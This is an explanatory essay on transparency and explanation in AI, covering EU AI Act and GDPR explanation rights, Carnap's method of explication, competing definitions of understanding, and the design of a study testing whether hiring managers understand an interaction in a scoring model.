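The EU's AI Act applies these words to different people. Article 13 is about the deployer, which in our example is the company. High-risk systems must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately, according to the European Commission's *Article 13*. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, as Teodorescu and colleagues note, and to detect anomalies and override the system. Article 86 lets people such as the applicant demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*.

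Article 13 of the Act makes transparency a means of interpreting outputs, while Article 86 makes explanation something that an affected person can ask for. But the Act's list of definitions doesn't include transparency, explanation or understanding, and other passages use these words differently. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72* quotes the preamble as saying that deployers should be able "to understand how the AI system works", which could require much more than interpreting a score. Article 50 also concerns transparency, but Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) explains that it requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to label certain AI-generated content, so a chatbot could comply while remaining completely opaque.

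The same display could help a company meet one requirement of Article 14 and make it harder to meet another. A panel that showed the hiring rule would help the manager interpret a score of 46, but if the apartment experiments are a good guide, it might also make the manager worse at detecting anomalies.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2019 Felzmann and colleagues described a lively debate among lawyers about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

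In that case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Its apparent explanation also suggested that her credit was very good, which didn't match the assessment that led to her rejection.

The Court also faced a jingle problem, because "meaningful" has different shades of meaning in the GDPR's official languages. The Dutch version emphasises usefulness, the Romanian relevance and the Spanish importance, while the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other, so the information must satisfy all of them.

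The Court of Justice of the European Union concluded that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court requires the explanation to be true ("actually applied"), as most philosophers do, and makes it depend on its audience ("intelligible"), as psychologists do. The Court's press release about the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

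By this standard, the hiring company couldn't satisfy the applicant's request by publishing its model's weights. The SHAP shares of −8 and −8 would be concise, but like "equal weighting", they don't show how the two features work together. The statement "With a good test result, your score would have been 62" comes closer to what the Court suggests, though the applicant would also need to know about the gap to contest the rule.

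The customer's right to an explanation doesn't guarantee that she can check it. An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose its formula, the customer's value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year. When a company objects that such information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. The system may then be more transparent to the regulator than to the customer. Söderlund (2025) argues in *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI* that transparency towards oversight bodies matters most for enforcing EU technology law.

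The GDPR and Article 86 also require explanations of different things. The GDPR requires an account of how an automated process used someone's personal data. Article 86 requires an account of the company's decision and the AI system's part in it, so it can apply even when a manager makes the final choice. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must also enable people to challenge decisions. AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already provides a similar right.

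### Which of these rules apply now?

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the AI Act shortly before it was due to apply. As of December 2026, the position for a private company's hiring system is as follows:

| Rule | Who benefits | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The company using the system | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | From 2 December 2027 |
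| AI Act, Article 86 | The applicant | Since 2 August 2026, but its reach is uncertain |
| GDPR, as interpreted in 2025 | The applicant, if the decision was fully automated | Now |

For AI systems in products such as medical devices, Articles 13 and 14 will not apply until 2 August 2028.

The new regulation left Article 86 unchanged, so the article began to apply on the Act's general start date. But it covers only certain high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, the Act might not require a company that bought its hiring system in 2026 and never changed it to give the applicant an explanation under Article 86.

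For now, the applicant's stronger claim is under the GDPR. The company could reply that a manager made the decision, but that reply is weak if the manager simply followed the score. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision when someone else relies heavily on it. The GDPR may change too. Kowalski reports that a proposal to amend it was still before the European Parliament in August 2026.

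## What should a study of people and explainable AI define?

Before researchers can test whether people understand an AI system, they have to decide what counts as understanding it. To do this, they can use a method that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called *explication*, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves a particular purpose.

### Replacing a vague concept

Carnap described the method most fully in 1950. He called the vague concept the *explicandum* and its replacement the *explicatum*. (These are different from the explanandum and explanans of an explanation.) One starts by clarifying informally which use of the word one has in mind. Alfred Tarski, for instance, defined "true" as it applies to sentences and left "true friend" alone. Then one proposes a replacement and judges it by four standards, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*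 describes:

- *Similarity*: it preserves the uses of the old concept that matter for the purpose.
- *Exactness*: it belongs to a clear and precise way of speaking.
- *Fruitfulness*: it helps people state laws or connect with established theories.
- *Simplicity*: it is the simplest option that does well on the other three.

A definition can sacrifice some similarity to better meet the other standards. Ordinary speakers counted whales as fish, but biologists stopped doing so because the narrower category was more useful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of "planet", which astronomers defined in 2006 as a nearly round body that orbits the sun and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. The definition excluded Pluto and kept the other eight planets.

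One of Carnap's own examples, the word "confirms", is useful for XAI. When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they may mean that H is now probable (P(H | E) is above some threshold) or that H is more probable than before (P(H | E) > P(H)). Evidence that raises a probability from 1% to 10% confirms the hypothesis in the second sense but not in the first. Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced this absurd result to mixing up the two senses.

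"Explanations help managers understand the system" can mean that explanations improve managers' understanding or that they make it good enough for the job. If an explanation raises managers' average test score from 20% to 40%, their understanding has improved, but they may still not understand the system well enough to do their jobs. Researchers should state in advance whether they are looking for an improvement or for a standard that people have to reach.

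Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem about it. Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the imprecision of ordinary language and disappear in a more exact one. Strawson's objection matters less to a company that wants to know whether its managers can use a hiring system than to a philosopher who wants to know what understanding is. But it is still a useful warning against definitions that are exact and simple but no longer about understanding, such as the number of seconds somebody spends reading an explanation.

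*An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) applies Carnap's standards to the information that explains a system. This is different from defining terms, because a chart could be clear and useful even if nobody had defined what it takes to understand it.

### Six kinds of ability

Speith and colleagues propose something close to an explication of understanding. They want a concept that draws on research in several disciplines, covers different people's needs, lets researchers measure understanding, and clarifies how understanding serves goals such as fairness. They compare the first requirement to similarity, one of Carnap's criteria for a good explication, and the other three to fruitfulness, another of his criteria.

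They argue that thinking of understanding as a set of abilities meets all four criteria. Philosophers often describe grasping in terms of abilities, and psychologists and teachers already test for them. Speith and colleagues sort the relevant abilities into six clusters, here with examples from our hiring system:

| Ability | What it involves | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Knowing what a piece of information refers to | The manager knows that 46 is a score and means rejection |
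| Assessing | Judging when something about the system is inadequate | The manager notices that a score depends on a misread date |
| Predicting | Anticipating what the system will do | The manager can say what a new applicant will score |
| Intervening | Changing the input or the system to reach a goal | The applicant retakes the test, or the developer removes the penalty |
| Explaining | Describing causes, or how the parts work together | The manager tells an applicant how the two features combine |
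| Designing | Specifying a whole system that meets certain requirements | The developer writes a new scoring rule that is accurate and fair |

The abilities tend to get harder from top to bottom, except that intervening and explaining are on the same level. The order isn't strict, because a developer might explain exactly how the model produced a score without knowing enough about recruitment to assess whether the score was reasonable. Training a neural network doesn't count as designing, because the developer doesn't specify how the network will work.

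The list helps to divide vague goals into specific tasks. In the paper's hiring example, April, a rejected applicant, wants to know whether the decision was fair to her, so she has to assess whether protected characteristics influenced it. Sam, an auditor, has to assess statistics about many decisions and predict that the system will keep meeting the chosen standard of fairness. If it doesn't meet that standard, a developer has to intervene. "Understanding the system to ensure fairness" therefore means something different for each of them and needs a different test in each case.

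Maya Krishnan objects that such abilities are a consequence of interpretability, not what interpretability is. For example, someone might understand a system but lack the words to explain it. Krishnan would also rather pursue fairness and other goals directly than define understanding first. Speith and colleagues reply that they want a useful concept of understanding, not a complete account of it. They add that lack of understanding is a problem for many different goals, so it is worth studying separately.

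People might also appear to have an ability without understanding anything. They could repeat a memorised explanation, or make lucky guesses about a system with few possible outputs. Speith and colleagues don't count these as explaining or predicting, and say researchers can detect them by asking people to reword the explanation or to predict a range of counterfactual cases. Speith and colleagues reject self-reports as a measure because these can't distinguish an ability from the feeling of having it.

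### Comprehension and enabledness

Buschmeier and colleagues combine comprehension (knowing that) and enabledness (knowing how), each at a shallow or deep level, in four ways:

| | Shallow enabledness | Deep enabledness |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow comprehension** | The manager can tell whether a score means an interview | The manager predicts most scores from long experience but can't state the rule |
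| **Deep comprehension** | The manager can state the rule but doesn't think of it when reading an application | The manager can state the rule and use it to advise applicants and catch errors |

Native speakers of English know when to say "I am reading" instead of "I read", but many couldn't explain why. A student of English may know the grammatical rule but be unable to follow it in conversation. Buschmeier and colleagues think that extreme mismatches between the two types of understanding are rare, because each supports the other and the deepest enabledness requires comprehension. They say a person with deep comprehension and deep enabledness has *agency* and can use their knowledge flexibly to reach their own goals.

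Buschmeier and colleagues also describe how understanding can grow. In their example, a bank's website rejects a client's loan application, and the client asks how the decision would change with a different income, loan amount or repayment period. The client learns that the inputs aren't independent, and that small changes to several of them may work better than a large change to one. With practice, the client gets better at predicting decisions and learns which loans they could get. But the client has to know how to ask such questions and interpret the answers. Buschmeier and colleagues would prefer a system that detected what the client had misunderstood and adapted its explanations.

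### Comparing the two proposals

Both proposals draw on Bloom's taxonomy of learning and distinguish several forms and degrees of understanding. In both, the right amount of understanding depends on the person's goal, so designers needn't always aim for the deepest kind.

The two schemes differ most on explaining. Speith and colleagues count it as one ability among others, while Buschmeier and colleagues treat a good explanation mainly as evidence of comprehension. The difference is smaller in practice, because Buschmeier and colleagues accept that comprehension can be observed only through what people can do. A researcher who wanted to measure comprehension would therefore test some of the abilities that Speith and colleagues list.

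The list of six abilities is the better guide to writing test questions, because predicting a score and knowing how to change it would both count as enabledness, but a person may be able to do only one. The four combinations are more useful for following how someone moves from one kind of understanding to another during a conversation.

Neither proposal defines how well someone has to perform to count as understanding. Speith and colleagues leave open which experiments best measure each ability, and they know of no experiment that tests the ability to design. Buschmeier and colleagues set no fixed boundary between shallow and deep understanding because it depends on the subject and the goal. They also acknowledge that their model leaves out the social setting and the difference between how well people understand and how well they think they do.

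In *Towards a BFO-based Ontology of Understanding in Explanatory Interactions*, Booshehri, Buschmeier and Cimiano separate the private process of understanding from "understanding displays", the signs of it that others can observe. A nod and a correct prediction are both displays, but a nod is much easier to produce without understanding.

### Definitions of explanation that name an audience

A study also has to define "explanation". In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described the goal of interpretability as explaining or presenting a model's outputs in understandable terms. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) objects that "understanding" and "terms" need at least as much clarification as "explanation". The *XAI Handbook* (2021) defines an explanation as a process of describing facts in a way that helps a person understand something about them, but this definition doesn't specify which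 person or for what purpose. More recent definitions specify both.

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares and combines four earlier formal definitions. It defines an explanation as information that helps a typical member of a target group understand what is being explained, given a particular context and goal. It also separates the context of the event from the context of the explanation. For example, a coffee machine rejects an order because it is being cleaned, and the customer learns the reason later from an app. The same distinction matters if our applicant asks for an explanation after the company has retrained its model.

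Leue and colleagues then tighten the definition by requiring the information to be "provably correct" and to contribute "measurably" to understanding. The first requirement rules out convincing falsehoods, but also most post-hoc accounts of opaque models, because nobody can prove them correct. Under the second, something counts as an explanation only if it has measurably helped someone understand, so a study can't find that an explanation failed.

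Leue and colleagues also adopt the six abilities proposed by Speith and colleagues. Speith and colleagues say that someone who understands a system *typically* has one or more of these abilities, but Leue and colleagues say that a person understands something *if and only if* they have one or more of them. By that rule, an applicant who merely recognises 46 as a score would understand the score. A study avoids this problem by naming the ability it requires.

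*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a particular language, for a particular audience and purpose. A model is *explainable* if at least one such representation is accurate, uses language the audience can understand, and meets the purpose. Merry, Riddle and Warren also want an explanation to consist of a hypothesis about what a part of the model does and evidence for it. Feature attributions alone don't qualify because they don't include a hypothesis.

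Merry and colleagues add that the way the parts combine needs its own explanation. If one part of a medical model calculates the risk from age and another the risk from blood pressure, readers still need to know whether the model adds the two risks, multiplies them or does something else. The hiring manager can't learn this from the shares of −8 and −8.

They tried their approach on PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. It has 12 predictors and 3 interaction terms. They explained each predictor, then four groups of predictors, then how the groups combine. For a model with 10,000 predictors, the explanation "they all add up" could be accurate but useless to almost everyone.

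In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) defines the explainability of a result as the capacity to construct an account of it for a specified question and audience. Researchers have to investigate separately whether the account is faithful and whether the audience understands it.

| Definition | What the explanation depends on | Must it be accurate? | Must it succeed with its audience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leue and colleagues, final version | Target group, context and goal | Yes, provably | Yes, measurably |
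| Merry and colleagues, for an explainable model | Audience, language and purpose | Yes | Yes, it must be understandable and meet the purpose |
| Zhong | Question, audience and context | A separate question | A separate question |

Zhong's definition suits an experiment best, because it lets researchers call something an explanation before they know whether it works. The stricter definitions make more sense as standards for a finished product.

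### Does the field need a single vocabulary?

Booshehri and colleagues argue that a shared vocabulary would let researchers combine their data and compare results. They don't expect everyone to hold the same theory, since more than one account of a subject may be accurate. Experts in each discipline could maintain their own part of the vocabulary.

However, people's purposes may be too varied for one definition to serve them all. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) concludes that no general definition of explainability works for every task and domain. A definition that required an account of the code would suit the developer of the hiring system but be useless to the applicant.

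*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) makes a more radical argument, starting from a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or its posture, and pointing alone doesn't show which. Labelled photographs leave a similar ambiguity for a neural network that learns from them. If every photograph of a wolf contains snow, the network may learn to associate the label "wolf" with snow.

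Demichelis then cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that people learn what words mean by using them in particular activities, or "language games". A rule for applying a word would itself need interpreting, which would require another rule, and so on. Developers turned to deep learning because they couldn't write rules for tasks such as recognising a cat. Demichelis concludes that looking for the rule behind a neural network's use of "cat" makes no sense, and that full explicability, an explanation as free of ambiguity as mathematics, is unattainable. Partial interpretations are still useful, and Demichelis considers them morally necessary because AI systems can discriminate.

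In one sense a network follows a rule, because its weights determine how it responds to each input. But there may be no short way to state that rule in everyday concepts. The hiring system's response to two yes-or-no entries fits in a table with four rows, so Demichelis's argument doesn't rule out a complete explanation of that part.

The argument is stronger for the earlier step of deciding what counts as an employment gap. If another model reads the applicants' CVs, it may have learned from examples whether to count parental leave or two months between jobs, and nobody may be able to state its criterion. A study of the scoring rule should therefore give participants applications already marked "gap" or "no gap", and leave the reading of CVs to a separate study.

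Demichelis also claims that only people's subjective sense of understanding can be evidence that they have understood. This is hard to reconcile with experiments in which people rated their understanding highly but then predicted a model's outputs badly. It also fits poorly with Wittgenstein's emphasis on use, which suggests looking at what a manager does with the scoring rule.

Researchers can use Carnap's method to avoid the dispute about vocabulary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no explicatum (the precise concept that replaces a vague one) is the single correct one, and several can coexist for different purposes. A study therefore needs only a definition that suits its own question. Another team may define the same word differently, which makes results harder to compare, but researchers can reduce this problem by reporting what people did. For example, "managers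 predicted new applicants' scores from a SHAP chart" is easier to compare with other results than "managers understood the system".

### A study of the hiring system

The researchers should first write down who has to understand what, for which goal, from which information, and which ability would show it:

| Person | What they must understand | Goal | Information | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
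| Applicant | What would have changed this decision | Decide whether to retake the test | A letter about the score | Intervening on the application |
| Manager | How the gap and the test result combine | Advise applicants and catch faulty scores | A chart or sentence on the screen | Predicting, intervening and assessing |
| Developer | How the program produces the penalty, and how training led to it | Repair the model | The code, the weights and the training data | Explaining, and intervening on the model |

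One experiment can't cover all of this, so suppose the researchers study managers. They could define their terms as follows:

- An *explanation* is the chart or sentence on the screen, whether or not it helps.
- *Transparency* is how much of the scoring rule the screen states.
- *Understanding* is the ability to predict the scores of at least 11 out of 12 new applicants.

With these definitions, the claim that an explanation produces understanding could turn out to be false.

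The participants should be managers who have never used the system. All of them learn that applicants need 60 points for an interview, that an applicant with neither an employment gap nor a low test result gets 62, and that an applicant with both gets 46. The researchers then randomly assign them to three groups. The first gets no further information. The second sees the SHAP chart, with −8 for the gap and −8 for the low test result. The third reads, "Together, an employment gap and a low test result lower the score by 16 points. Neither lowers it alone." The first group is necessary because people might assume that each feature lowers the score by 8 points even without seeing the chart.

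The session could run like this:

1. Participants study the information, which stays on the screen because managers would have it at work.
2. They rate how well they understand the scoring, from 1 to 7.
3. They write down the score they expect for each of 12 new applicants. Three applicants have neither feature, three have only a gap, three have only a low test result, and three have both. Irrelevant details such as home town vary.
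4. They advise a rejected applicant on what would have led to an interview.
5. They review a set of scores, some of which are wrong.
6. They explain in their own words why two applicants who differ only in their test results got different scores.
7. They rate their understanding again.

Participants can't give the explanation in step 6 by copying the sentence from the screen, because that sentence wouldn't answer the question. Two people who don't know which group a participant was in should mark the explanation.

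The number of participants a study needs depends on the size of the difference the researchers expect. If they expect 50% of one group and 70% of another to meet the standard, they need about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Questions that separate the real rule from the additive one

The most likely mistake is to read the chart as two separate penalties, which amounts to learning an additive surrogate. The test therefore needs questions that people with this mistaken rule would answer differently from people who have learned the real one:

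| Question | Ability | Answer from the real rule | Answer from the additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does an applicant with neither feature score? | Predicting | 62 | 62 |
| What does an applicant with both features score? | Predicting | 46 | 46 |
| What does an applicant with only a gap score? | Predicting | 62 | 54 |
| What does an applicant with only a low test result score? | Predicting | 62 | 54 |
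| Would a good test result have been enough to get the applicant with both features an interview? | Intervening | Yes | No |
| The screen shows 54 for an applicant with a gap and a good test result. Is this an error? | Assessing | Yes | No |

The two rules give the same answers to questions about applicants with neither feature or both. If a study tested managers only on rejected applicants, everyone who had learned the additive rule would get full marks, because all rejected applicants have both features.

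But the researchers can't leave those cases out. Someone who answers 62 for everybody is right about every applicant with only one feature, and wrong only about applicants with both. This person gets 9 of the 12 predictions right, while someone who has learned the additive rule gets 6. Judged by the total alone, a manager who thinks neither feature matters would rank above one who knows which features matter but combines them wrongly. The researchers should therefore also report the answers for each kind of applicant. It also helps to ask for a score rather than only "interview" or "rejection", because different wrong scores point to different mistaken rules.

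Some of the errors in step 5 should instead test whether managers check the application at all, which people who can predict a model's outputs don't always do. Suppose an applicant with no gap and a low test result has a score of 46 because the system misread a date. Managers who have learned the real rule expect 62 and those who have learned the additive rule expect 54, so both groups should object.

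### What self-ratings would miss

Suppose the study produced these invented results:

| Group | Average self-rating (1 to 7) | Correct scores for applicants with only one feature | Participants who met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.8 | 20% | 15% |
| SHAP chart | 5.6 | 10% | 5% |
| Sentence stating the rule | 5.6 | 90% | 85% |

Managers who saw the chart made slightly worse predictions than those who saw no explanation, but felt much more confident. A researcher who had collected only the self-ratings would conclude that the chart worked as well as the sentence and much better than no explanation.

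Careful thought might not correct this confidence. The two shares add up to the 16 points between 62 and 46, so the additive rule fits everything on the screen. The usual way to expose an illusion of understanding is to ask people to write out a full explanation, but that might fail here because managers could write one based on the additive rule without getting stuck. They would discover the mistake only if they saw the real score of an applicant with just one of the features. That could happen at work, so the researchers might repeat the test after managers have used the system for a month.

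Self-ratings are still worth collecting alongside the test. If participants say how sure they are of each prediction, researchers can separate managers who predict 54 but know they are guessing from those who are certain. A manager who is unsure may run the model again before advising an applicant, while one who is certain will probably tell the applicant not to bother retaking the test.
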